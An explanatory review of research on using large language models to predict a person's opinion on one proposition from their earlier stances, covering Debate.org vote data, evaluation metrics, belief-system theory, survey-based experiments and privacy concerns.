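# Predicting a person's opinions from their earlier stances with large language models

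## The prediction task and how success is measured

Belief prediction is the task of inferring a person's opinion on one issue from their positions on others. The predictor might be a statistical formula, another person or a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It receives a list of the person's prior stances, which are propositions they have already accepted or rejected, and must predict whether they would agree or disagree with a proposition the list does not cover. Social scientists could use such predictions to fill gaps in surveys or to map which beliefs tend to occur together. The same ability would let a company or a campaign infer opinions that people never disclosed.

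*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example from Debate.org, a now-closed website where people argued over propositions and voted on them. One user had disagreed that some cryptids (creatures like Bigfoot) are real and that humans are God's main focus. He had agreed that humans should rely more on logic than on faith, and that the X-Men would beat the Avengers in a battle between their film versions. In this version of the test, the model also had a short profile describing him as a 23-year-old libertarian and agnostic. It had to predict his vote on a fifth proposition, that the creation of the universe cannot be explained without a God. The model inferred from his two votes on God and faith that he was an atheist, and predicted that he would disagree. The X-Men vote does not obviously help with this prediction, and real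 voting records contain many votes like it.

A single guess of this sort proves little, so researchers repeat the test over thousands of votes withheld from the model. They also run a blind condition, in which the model gets the proposition but nothing about the person. Its score there comes from general knowledge of which propositions are popular, so researchers measure the contribution of the person's record as the improvement over that score.

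### Tasks that look similar

Stance detection is an older problem in which the person has already written about the issue, and the program has to decide which side the text takes. The difficulty is in interpreting the language. For example, *"The policy is harsh but necessary"*, from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), is negative in tone but supports the policy. In belief prediction there is no such text to interpret. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction relevant to both tasks, between a stance, which is generally a public statement, and an attitude, which is a private evaluation and need not match the stance. Votes on a debate site are public statements, so a model that predicts them well is predicting the positions people take publicly. These are probably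 close to what people think, but could differ on sensitive subjects.

Much of the work on LLMs and surveys concerns groups. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked an LLM what share of Americans would choose each answer to a poll question, and got more accurate shares this way than by simulating respondents one at a time. Predicting a group's overall answers is much easier than predicting each member's answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 people support a policy. A program that assigns 60 "yes" answers and 40 "no" answers at random matches the group's totals exactly, but on average it is right about only 52 of the 100 people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, use almost the same procedure as a lower baseline, shuffling the real answers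 among the respondents, and score individual-level prediction separately from the match with groups.

Many simulations try to predict individuals' opinions but describe each person only by traits such as age, sex, education and party. Two people with the same description then get the same prediction, however much they disagree. Earlier stances give the model information specific to each person. In the tests in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), LLMs given only demographics never beat the best simple statistical predictor.

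### Why one opinion might reveal another

The standard account of why this could work comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) describes a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by "constraint", which it defines as how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict that the person holds certain others. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension programme, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes. On this definition, a belief predictor's accuracy measures constraint, but only as a lower limit, since a better predictor may find links that a worse one misses.

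Converse asked where the links between opinions come from. A few are logical. For example, nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, tax less and improve its budget balance at once. But he thought that logic alone governs only a small part of what people believe, and even there they often ignore it. Among American adults of his day, those who wanted more welfare services tended to insist more on cutting taxes.

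Other opinions are linked by a general outlook, or ideology. A person who believes in the survival of the fittest may derive many particular opinions from it. The derivation feels logical to that person, but outsiders find it harder to reproduce. For example, the Shakers, an American sect, prized machinery and built a prototype of the washing machine. They also lived plainly, celibately and apart from politics, and most of this was true of other withdrawn sects, so a visitor who knew the Amish would have expected the Shakers to shun machinery.

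Converse gave most weight to social contact. People in similar positions share interests and information. Opinions also spread in packages, so a listener can pick up that two views go together without learning why. These links can change. In 1964 the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. A predictor cannot work out such pairings from first principles and has to learn them from people, which is one reason to think that a model trained on human writing might do well.

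Debate.org offers some evidence of constraint. Its users could record positions on 48 "big issues" such as abortion and gun control. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, gave those positions to a simple statistical classifier, which distinguished self-described conservatives from self-described liberals with 92.43% accuracy, compared with 57.70% for always guessing "conservative". For Christians and atheists, the corresponding figures were 82.81% and 52.70%. Predicting a single further opinion is harder than this task, in which the classifier had dozens of stances per person, all on prominent controversies, and had to recover a broad label that people had chosen for themselves.

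### Why it might not

Converse concluded that most people's attitudes are only loosely connected. He compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate, asking both about much the same issues. His measure of association is 0 when two answers are unrelated. Between pairs of domestic issues, it averaged 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Between issues and party preference, it averaged 0.39 and 0.11 respectively. The candidates' average between a domestic and a foreign issue was 0.25, slightly higher than the public's average between two domestic issues.

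Some opinions were also linked in opposite ways among candidates and voters. A candidate who favoured federal aid to education was likely to favour engagement abroad too, but Converse wrote that the same inference about ordinary voters would have been less accurate than assuming no connection. Much political writing comes from people who resemble the candidates more than the voters, so a language model could learn how opinions go together in that group and wrongly assume the same pattern in other people.

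Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, review arguments that simple correlations understate constraint and that it has grown since Converse's day. They still judge that ordinary voters' opinions correlate weakly across policy areas, and cite a 2019 estimate that only about 20% to 40% of the US public hold constrained opinions. In their own experiments, changing one opinion mostly did not change related ones, even among political elites. Prediction from a fixed record may still work, because it requires only that views occur together. But a model's success at predicting someone's votes gives no reason to expect that persuading the person on one issue would change their view on another.

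According to *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023), a sizeable share of people who report ideologically inconsistent preferences know that they are doing so, and reminding respondents of ideological norms before asking about policy makes their answers more consistent. The Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs* describes a finding by Mark Brandt of Michigan State University that beliefs which go together across society are not necessarily connected in the same way for an individual. A predictor that relies on the society-wide pattern will be wrong about a person whose beliefs don't follow it, and more data on other people will not correct the error.

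### The Debate.org records

Several of the studies use the same collection of votes, which Durmus and Cardie (2019) gathered for *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation on Online Debating*. It covers 78,376 debates in 23 categories, from politics and religion to music and films, and includes profiles of 45,348 users. In each debate, one user argued for the proposition in the title (PRO) and another argued against it (CON). Other users could vote on who had argued better and state which side they agreed with before and after the debate. They could also choose a tie.

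Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models for modelling human beliefs*, turned these records, which they date from October 2007 to September 2018, into belief statements. They took the side each voter agreed with after the debate, dropped ties, and counted the two debaters as voters for their own sides. They used a fixed template, so a PRO vote on "Abortion is morally justified" became "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified", and a CON vote became the same sentence with "disagree". Since the vote follows the debate, the arguments will have just produced some of these stances.

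The template works only if the title is a proposition, and users wrote their own titles. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, to filter the 68,900 distinct titles, and it rejected 8,914, including "Batman vs. Spiderman", "Rap battle" and "How many donuts are too many donuts". On a sample of 50 titles, its classifications matched the majority of three human judges, all co-authors of the study, 88% of the time. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) instead wrote clear propositions by hand for 833 political debates. In one of their examples, the debate was titled only "Abortion", and the PRO side argued that abortion should be illegal.

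After filtering, Lee and colleagues had 59,986 titles and 40,280 users. They report 192,307 votes in their description of the method but 197,306 in their main text; Malone and colleagues, who built on the same processed data, also use the lower figure. Either figure gives an average of fewer than five votes per user, and the typical user cast fewer than the average because a small number of enthusiasts voted hundreds of times. When Malone and colleagues kept only users with at least five statements, 5,775 remained, about one in seven of the total, and these users account for about 62% of the votes. A score that pools all votes therefore gives more weight to heavy users of an American debating site, who may well have firmer and better-connected opinions than most people.

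### How a language model makes the guess

Prompting is the simplest method. The researcher gives the model the person's prior stances and the new proposition, asks for "agree" or "disagree", and leaves the model unchanged. How the researcher extracts the answer can matter a good deal. The researcher can, for example, read the probability the model assigns to each possible first word, or restrict its output to the permitted options. Ahnert and colleagues found that restricting the output generally worked better for predicting individual survey answers.

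An embedding model does not write an answer. It converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the model Lee and colleagues used), which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. Two measures of closeness are common. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points *a* and *b*:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores how far the points lie from the origin and compares only their directions:

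$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It doesn't depend on their length, so the points (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they are a distance of 2 apart. Malone and colleagues removed any known statement whose cosine similarity to the proposition under test was above 0.8, because a near-copy of the question would reveal the answer. Embeddings can also be used to make the prediction, by checking whether the "agree" or the "disagree" version of a new statement is closer to the person's earlier statements.

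Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of the task, which changes its numerical settings. It makes a text-generating model more likely to produce the answers that real people gave. In an embedding model, it moves the points that represent texts. Lee and colleagues used it to build a belief space in which views held by the same people lie close together.

### Accuracy and macro F1

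Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. Its well-known weakness is that a predictor can score high without using any information about the person when most people give the same answer. The majority baseline is such a predictor, since it always guesses the most common answer in its training data.

Suppose that 532 of 1,000 votes are PRO, and the baseline always guesses PRO. Its accuracy is 0.532. The F1 score looks at one answer at a time and combines two quantities: precision, the share of PRO guesses that are correct, and recall, the share of actual PRO votes that the predictor finds. Here precision is 0.532 and recall is 1, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

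$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.532\times 1}{0.532+1}=0.695$$

The baseline misses all 468 CON votes, so its F1 for CON is 0. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two answers, (0.695 + 0) / 2 = 0.347. Lee and colleagues report these figures for the majority baseline on the Debate.org votes. The table compares them with a coin flip and adds a case in which 90% of votes fall on one side.

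| Predictor | Accuracy | F1, common answer | F1, rare answer | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the common answer, 53.2% split | 0.532 | 0.695 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Coin flip, 53.2% split | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.483 | 0.499 |
| Always the common answer, 90% split | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Coin flip, 90% split | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.405 |

Accuracy and macro F1 can each mislead when reported alone. On the lopsided questions, a predictor with no information about the person can reach an accuracy of 0.9 by always giving the most common answer. Macro F1 penalizes that strategy, but on the near-even Debate.org votes a model can raise its macro F1 from 0.347 to about 0.5 just by varying its answers at random. On those votes, there is evidence that a model used information about the person only if its accuracy exceeds 0.532, its macro F1 exceeds about 0.5, and it scores higher than it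 does in the blind condition. These thresholds depend on the data. Rescala and colleagues kept ties as a third possible answer, so random guessing in their test is right only a third of the time, and an accuracy of 0.45 would be better than chance.

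## Prompting unmodified models with a person's debate votes

An early attempt to predict Debate.org votes by prompting produced poor predictions. Lee and colleagues tested Llama-2-13b-chat, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numerical settings a model learns in training), as a comparison for an embedding model they had trained. The prompt listed a user's earlier belief statements and continued "Based on these statements, do you think you might agree or disagree", followed by a new debate title. They instructed the model to choose one of the two words without explaining why. The test excluded about 15% of the data because it exceeded the model's limit on input length.

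Llama 2 reached an accuracy of 0.537 and a macro F1 of 0.371, compared with 0.532 and 0.347 for a baseline that always predicts the more common vote. The votes split almost evenly, so a macro F1 this low means that the model gave the same answer nearly every time and can't have made much use of the lists of each person's votes. Malone and colleagues later ran a much larger test with newer models and a different prompt. Their models did use the lists, but the gains were modest.

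### How the larger test worked

Malone and colleagues used 119,119 belief statements from users who each had at least five. They sorted each user's statements by date, used the oldest 80% as prior stances and tested the models on the newest 20%. A random split would have let the models use later votes to predict earlier ones, whereas anyone using such a predictor in practice would have to predict new opinions from past ones.

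This left 92,267 statements as context and 26,852 as test items, or about 16 and 5 per user. The number of context statements varied widely between users, with a standard deviation of 38. Malone and colleagues also removed near-copies of the test items from the context, using the similarity limit of 0.8 described earlier. Other votes on the same subject could stay, so the context for predicting a vote about God might well include several earlier votes about God.

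The nine models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and all were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Malone and colleagues did not train the models further or give them solved examples of the task, a setup called zero-shot. Each model predicted every test vote under four conditions: blind, with demographics, with prior stances, and with both.

### The prompt and a sample answer

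The software library DSPy generated the prompts, so all nine models received the same layout. The standing instructions define three inputs, which are the person's background, their known beliefs, and a proposition on which their attitude is unknown. They require written reasoning followed by a prediction of "True" if the person is likely to agree and "False" otherwise. Writing out the reasoning first often improves answers on complex problems, but Lee and colleagues' prompt had ruled it out. For the other conditions, Malone and colleagues deleted the fields that did not apply.

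The background field for the 23-year-old libertarian from the previous section's example also lists him as married, with some college education and an income below $25,000. Users could withhold details, and his ethnicity appears as "Not Saying". A numbered list of his four known beliefs follows, and the proposition about God and the creation of the universe comes last.

The model's prediction that he would disagree is sensible, but its written reasoning relies on his "established atheism", which it inferred from only a few hints. His profile describes him as agnostic, and he did not deny God's existence in any of his four votes. A believer could also disagree that humans are God's main focus.

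### Results for the nine models

The table gives macro F1 multiplied by 100, as Malone and colleagues report it.

| Model | Blind | Demographics | Prior stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 (14B) | 52.5 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 52.6 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 51.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 50.1 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 51.1 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 56.6 |
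| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama (8B) | 47.3 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 50.9 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 47.2 | 53.5 | 51.9 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen (7B) | 50.9 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Average | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

In the blind condition, the models averaged 51.5% accuracy, about the same as flipping a coin. Whatever they had learned about which propositions are popular barely helped them predict these votes, so nearly all of the later improvement comes from information about the person. With both kinds of information, average accuracy rose to 58.1%.

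Prior stances beat demographics by only half a point on average, but by 1.3 to 2.0 points for the four best models. Demographics did better for three of the other five. This may be because a label such as "libertarian" is easy to use, whereas a model given a list of miscellaneous votes has to work out which ones matter. If so, tests on small models understate the value of prior stances.

Malone and colleagues also combined the nine models' predictions by vote. With both kinds of information, the vote scored 61.7, compared with an average of 57.8 for the individual models, which they take as a sign that the models make partly different errors. But Phi 4 and Qwen3 each scored higher alone than the vote did, so voting mostly made up for the weaker models.

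These scores are hard to interpret because Malone and colleagues did not ask people to make the same predictions from the same lists. A score of 63.5 could be poor or close to the best that the evidence allows. They point out that recorded votes don't always reflect what users believe, and that a user's earlier statements may be irrelevant to the new proposition or even conflict with it. The embedding model that Lee and colleagues trained on the site's votes scored 0.59 on a different division of the votes, so the scores can't be used to tell which method is better.

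### Differences between subjects

The results vary widely between Debate.org's 23 categories. For four of them, the table shows the average result of the nine models, then the result of the models' vote.

| Subject (test votes) | Scoring | Blind | Demographics | Prior stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (5,815) | Average | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| | Vote | 51.9 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
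| Religion (4,540) | Average | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| | Vote | 50.8 | 67.8 | 69.6 | 72.1 |
| Sports (654) | Average | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| | Vote | 46.3 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 55.3 |
| Entertainment (1,172) | Average | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| | Vote | 52.7 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| All 23 categories (26,852) | Average | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| | Vote | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 61.7 |

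Religion is by far the easiest subject to predict. Politics and religion together supply almost two fifths of the test votes, so they strongly affect the overall figures. For both subjects, demographics give better predictions than prior stances on the average score but worse ones when the models' predictions are combined by vote, so it is unclear which is more useful.

Prior stances had their clearest advantage in sports, where the models' votes were 50.3% accurate with demographics and 58.4% accurate with prior stances, each with a standard deviation of about 2 points. In entertainment, accuracy ranged only from 50.8% to 53.4% across the four conditions, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points, so neither kind of information clearly helped.

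Malone and colleagues sort the categories into three groups, according to whether prior stances alone, demographics alone or both together gave the highest score. Much of this grouping probably reflects chance. In at least seven of the 23 categories, the best condition depends on whether one averages the models or lets them vote. In fashion, where demographics alone did best, the models' combined vote correctly predicted 32 of the 50 test votes with demographics and 28 with prior stances. In travel, demographics appear to do real harm, since the combined vote correctly predicted 27 of the 58 test votes in the blind condition and only 20 with demographics. With so many small categories, one or two results like this are to be expected.

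Even for the larger categories, the standard deviations are probably too small. They are close to the values expected if every vote were independent (for politics, √(0.25 / 5,815) is about 0.7 points, and the reported values are 0.6 to 0.7). But many votes come from the same heavy users, and predictions for the same user are likely to be right or wrong together.

### Do demographics and prior stances carry different information?

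Malone and colleagues think that demographics, which show how people with a similar background tend to answer, should help most in predicting beliefs tied to social identity. They expect prior stances to help most with idiosyncratic beliefs, because background is a poor guide to these and prior stances show what the particular person thinks.

The results for demographics fit this account fairly well. Adding demographics raised the average score by 13.1 points in religion, 8.0 in economics and 7.4 in politics, compared with 2.0 in sports and 0.5 in games. It slightly lowered scores in entertainment and music.

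The results for prior stances fit less well. Among the big categories, prior stances also helped most in religion, where the gain was 12.3 points, about twice the gain in sports. If the two sources carried separate information, their gains should roughly add up when a model has both. In religion, the separate gains sum to 25.4 points, but the combined gain was 15.7. In politics, they sum to 14.1, but the combined gain was 8.4. Shortfalls this large suggest that the two sources mostly gave the models the same information on these subjects.

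This overlap is unsurprising because the demographic profiles include users' self-declared political and religious ideology, alongside age, sex, education, ethnicity, income and relationship status. "Agnostic" is close to a stance on whether God exists, and "libertarian" summarises dozens of political positions. Malone and colleagues did not test the profile without these two fields, so demographics in the ordinary sense may contribute little to the gains in religion and politics. The cleanest comparison would be between prior stances and a profile limited to fields such as age, sex and education, and prior stances would probably win by more than half a point.

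The reason for the gain in sports is also unclear. Lee and colleagues observe that opinions on popular culture are hard to predict unless the user has already voted on something similar. A model given earlier votes about football may predict a new vote about football without representing how the person's wider beliefs fit together. To find out whether those wider beliefs contribute to the gain, researchers would have to withhold all votes on the subject under test. Malone and colleagues leave prediction across subjects to future work.

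### Tests with newer models

The nine models Malone and colleagues tested were small even at the time, and much stronger ones are now available. The most similar tests of newer models use surveys instead of debate votes. Surveys avoid some of the problems of Debate.org, whose records end in 2018 and come from people who enjoy arguing online.

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) examined whether demographics still help once a model has seen some of a person's answers. They used a 2019 Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality and the American part of a 2023 international survey on national identity. For each survey, they gave the model eight of a respondent's answers and asked for the probability of each possible answer to a new question. They then added a profile with 15 fields. The Pew profile includes religion but, unlike the Debate.org profiles, omits party and political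 ideology.

They measured errors with the Brier score, which compares the probability a model gives each answer with what the person chose:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)^2$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for answer *k*, and *y* is 1 for the answer the person chose and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. With two possible answers, a model that puts 70% on the person's answer scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and one that puts 50% on each scores 0.5.

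The profile lowered the median Brier score of eleven open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, by 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the other survey. Wang and colleagues varied the number of earlier answers for some models, and the profile helped those models less as the number grew. They also tested three commercial models on the Pew survey, and two of them, GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, gained about twice as much from the profile as the median open-weight model. So demographics remain slightly useful to stronger models, but eight earlier answers already supply most of what a profile could add.

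*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the design of the Debate.org test because it also predicted later answers from earlier ones. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data from a long-running panel of Dutch households. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of respondents' answers with no information about the respondents, 50.7% with 34 background variables, and 52.1% with a summary of earlier answers as well. Adding the earlier answers most related to the questions at hand raised the figure to 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better, at 53.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse.

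Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, so 53% here is better than 53% on Debate.org would be. The size of the improvement is more informative than the raw score. Much more capable models, given far more background on each person, gained about five points over having no information, no more than the small models gained from debate votes. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but this one gives no evidence that the modest scores on Debate.org came only from using weak models. Jia and colleagues did not test earlier answers alone, so their study can't show whether those would have predicted better than the background variables.

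Average accuracy may also miss part of what earlier answers contribute. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated people's attitudes to retirement saving, giving some models only demographics and others a larger set of answers from the same field. With demographics alone, the answers drifted towards the population average. The simulated people were also unrealistically knowledgeable, rarely giving the wrong or "don't know" answers that real people give.

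### How many earlier stances to include

Malone and colleagues found no consistent trend in model scores as the number of prior stances given as context rose to 50, and beyond 50 the scores of most models fell. They suggest that the models have trouble combining large amounts of information, which would fit other findings that performance drops on long inputs.

However, their comparison is between different people. Users with more than 50 context statements are the site's most active voters, and they may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as voting on a wider range of subjects. But Lee and colleagues' trained embedding model did better when the test included users with longer voting histories, so heavy voters do not seem to be unpredictable in general. More likely, small models have trouble handling a long list in a prompt. To confirm this, researchers would have to give a model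 shorter and longer versions of the same person's record.

One remedy is to choose which statements go into the prompt. The results of Jia and colleagues give this some support, since adding the most relevant earlier answers to the summary raised the share of matches by about one point for each of the three models. Some of that small gain may come simply from including actual answers alongside the summary.

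### Privacy and stereotyping

Malone and colleagues warn that inferring attitudes from a few cues raises problems of privacy and consent, and that errors could misrepresent people. Religion is among the most sensitive subjects, and the models predicted it most accurately. Their vote was right on about 70% of religious propositions with prior stances alone, and on 72% with the profile added. Predictions about sports and entertainment were too close to chance to expose much. The religious predictions are accurate enough to be intrusive across a large population, but an organisation acting on them would still be wrong about 28% of the time.

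Removing names from the record offers limited protection. Wang and colleagues counted how many of their Pew respondents had a unique combination of details in the public survey file. Region, sex, age group and education singled out 0.1% of them, the eight earlier answers in a prompt singled out 18%, and the two sets of details combined singled out 90%.

Wang and colleagues also found that models can give heavy weight to a demographic label. They gave each model a respondent's own eight answers together with the profile of a randomly chosen stranger. People with incomes of at least $100,000 were actually 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. The median model predicted a gap of 51 points when people were grouped by the income in the prompt, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their actual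 income. GPT-6.1 Terra also predicted individuals' answers less accurately with a stranger's profile than with no profile.

A correct label can also lead models to wrong predictions. Roman Catholics in the Pew survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide an adequate retirement income. Seven of the eleven open-weight models predicted that atheists were more likely to say so, even though the prompt included each person's true religion and eight of their answers.

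## Survey experiments that predict one attitude from others

Debate.org users chose which debates to vote on, so a model predicting a vote about God often had earlier votes about God to work from. Surveys make it easier to test whether a model can predict a person's views on one topic from their views on others, because many people answer the same questions and researchers can control which answers the model sees. For example, they can withhold all of a person's answers about guns and have the model predict them from that person's answers about climate change.

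### Prompting with the most similar answers

Much of this work uses OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built from American public opinion polls for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They used it to compare the opinions in language models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups, and found that models reflected some groups poorly, such as widowed people and those aged 65 or over. The dataset also keeps each respondent's answers together, so other researchers could use it to predict individuals' opinions.

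Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, did this with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation. They sampled 100 people for each of the 15 topics in OpinionQA, gave the model up to 16 of a person's answers on the topic, and tested it on the person's other answers. In some versions they gave the model only the three or eight earlier answers whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to that of the new question. The table shows the share of answers the model got exactly right, and the share it got right when options such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely" counted as one.

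| Information in the prompt | Exact answer | Merged options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Demographics and ideology | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Demographics, ideology and all earlier answers | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 3 most similar answers only | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 8 most similar answers only | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Demographics, ideology and 8 most similar answers | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Three well-chosen answers without a profile matched the exact accuracy of a full profile plus up to 16 answers. The benefit of adding answers to the profile varied by topic. With the eight most similar answers added, exact accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.63 on guns but fell from 0.49 to 0.48 on automation.

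Hwang and colleagues also argue that opinions and ideology do not predict each other, because around 80% of the pairs of people with similar opinions had different ideologies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 84% of all pairs in their data had different ideologies, whatever their opinions. On political views, 40% of the pairs with similar opinions shared an ideology, compared with 17% of all pairs on that topic. On privacy, the two figures were almost the same.

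### Could the model be copying?

Opinion surveys often ask several versions of one question. The gun survey, for example, asked how important it is for gun owners with children at home to keep their guns unloaded, and how important it is for those without children at home to take safety courses. A program could often predict a person's answer correctly by repeating their answer to the most similar earlier question, without using any information about which opinions go together. Selecting the most similar earlier answers for the prompt makes this shortcut easier.

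One error that Hwang and colleagues describe looks like this kind of copying. A black Democrat had answered that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. The next question asked whether "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" did. From the profile alone, the model correctly predicted "describes me well". With the earlier answers added, it predicted "does not describe me well".

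Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested whether a model could predict attitudes without such help. They turned 64 varied OpinionQA questions into statements and had 376 US adults, recruited through an online service, rate each one on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The participants included 198 Democrats and 85 Republicans. Because everyone rated every statement, Ma and Powell could calculate the correlation for each of the 2,016 pairs of statements. Some statements on different subjects were strongly correlated. For example, agreement that the government should prioritise climate change had a correlation of 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society.

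They then put the same pairs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each prompt gave one statement, one person's supposed answer to it, and a second statement to predict. Predicting each of the 64 statements from each of the other 63, with five possible answers to the given statement, took 64 × 63 × 5 = 20,160 prompts. The implied correlation was near 1 if predicted agreement about guns rose steadily with stated agreement about climate change, and near −1 if it fell steadily.

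The implied correlations had a correlation of .80 with the human ones. When Ma and Powell kept only pairs of statements whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.20, the figure was still .77. (An earlier preprint by Ma and Powell, which counted each pair twice, once in each direction, gives .77 and .724.) These pairs contained no near-duplicates, so GPT-4o could not have produced this result by copying the answer to a near-duplicate question, and must have learned something about which views go together among Americans.

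Ma and Powell think that similar wording still biased GPT-4o somewhat. Among pairs of statements that were less strongly linked among people than their wording would suggest, the model ranked the link too high in 64% of cases. Among pairs that were more strongly linked than their wording would suggest, it ranked the link too low in 72%. But any imperfect predictor would show some of this pattern, because pairs selected for an unusually low human correlation tend to get estimates that are too high, whatever causes the predictor's errors. A more direct measure suggests a small effect, since the similarity of two statements correlated at only .12 with the strength of the link GPT-4o implied.

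### The right direction but the wrong strength

GPT-4o generally got the direction of the link between two opinions right, but was much worse at judging its strength. The human correlations formed a roughly normal distribution between −0.65 and 0.76, so most were fairly weak. GPT-4o's implied correlations clustered near −1 and 1, which means it treated weak links as almost perfect ones.

Some of this exaggeration comes from the calculation. Suppose that, as the stated answer goes from 1 to 5, the model predicts 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. These predictions never reach either end of the scale, yet their correlation with the stated answers is 0.95. Real people who give the same answer to the first statement vary in their answers to the second, which lowers the correlation. Using one prediction per stated answer leaves out this variation. Ma and Powell tried sampling the model repeatedly and asking it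 for probabilities, but report that neither produced much variability, so the model also seems to have been overconfident.

A simple case shows what this does to predictions about individuals. Suppose that half the population agrees with each of two statements, and that the correlation between them is *r*. Then the share of people agreeing with the first statement who also agree with the second is

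$$P=\frac{1+r}{2}$$

At the correlation of 0.58 found for climate change and guns, 79 out of 100 people who agree with one statement would agree with the other. A model that used a correlation of 0.95 would predict 97 or 98. The table compares that model with one that uses the true share. Both are scored with the Brier score from the previous section, where lower is better and an even guess between two answers scores 0.5.

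| True correlation | Agree with the second statement, out of 100 | Brier score, true share known | Brier score, correlation assumed to be 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 79 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Both models would predict "agree" for all 100 people, so their accuracy would be identical. But the overconfident model would assign nearly 100% probability to the wrong answer for 21 or 40 of them. With the weaker link, it would score much worse than a model given no information about the person.

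Exaggerating a link can also lower accuracy when the link makes a majority opinion less likely. Suppose 70% of the public supports a policy, but only 60% of conservatives do. The best prediction for a conservative is still "support". A model that exaggerates the difference enough to predict "oppose" for conservatives will be right about them 40% of the time instead of 60%.

### Predicting real respondents from dissimilar answers

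The 20,160 prompts did not describe any actual participant, but in their third study, Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o three or eight of a participant's real answers and asked it to predict another. They chose the answers in two ways. One method, following Hwang and colleagues, took the statements most similar to the target. The other removed every statement with a cosine similarity above 0.20, then took the remaining statements that correlated most strongly with the target in the human data.

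For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, for each target and each set of predictors, and tested it on participants not used in its training. They call this the "oracle" and treat its score as the highest achievable with those predictors. "Oracle" is too strong a name for a model trained on fewer than 376 people, and they acknowledge that a better predictor may be possible.

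| Predictors | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

GPT-4o lost only about three points when it had no similar statement to copy from. The random forest lost about the same with three predictors and slightly more with eight, so most of the loss probably comes from weaker evidence rather than a difficulty specific to the language model.

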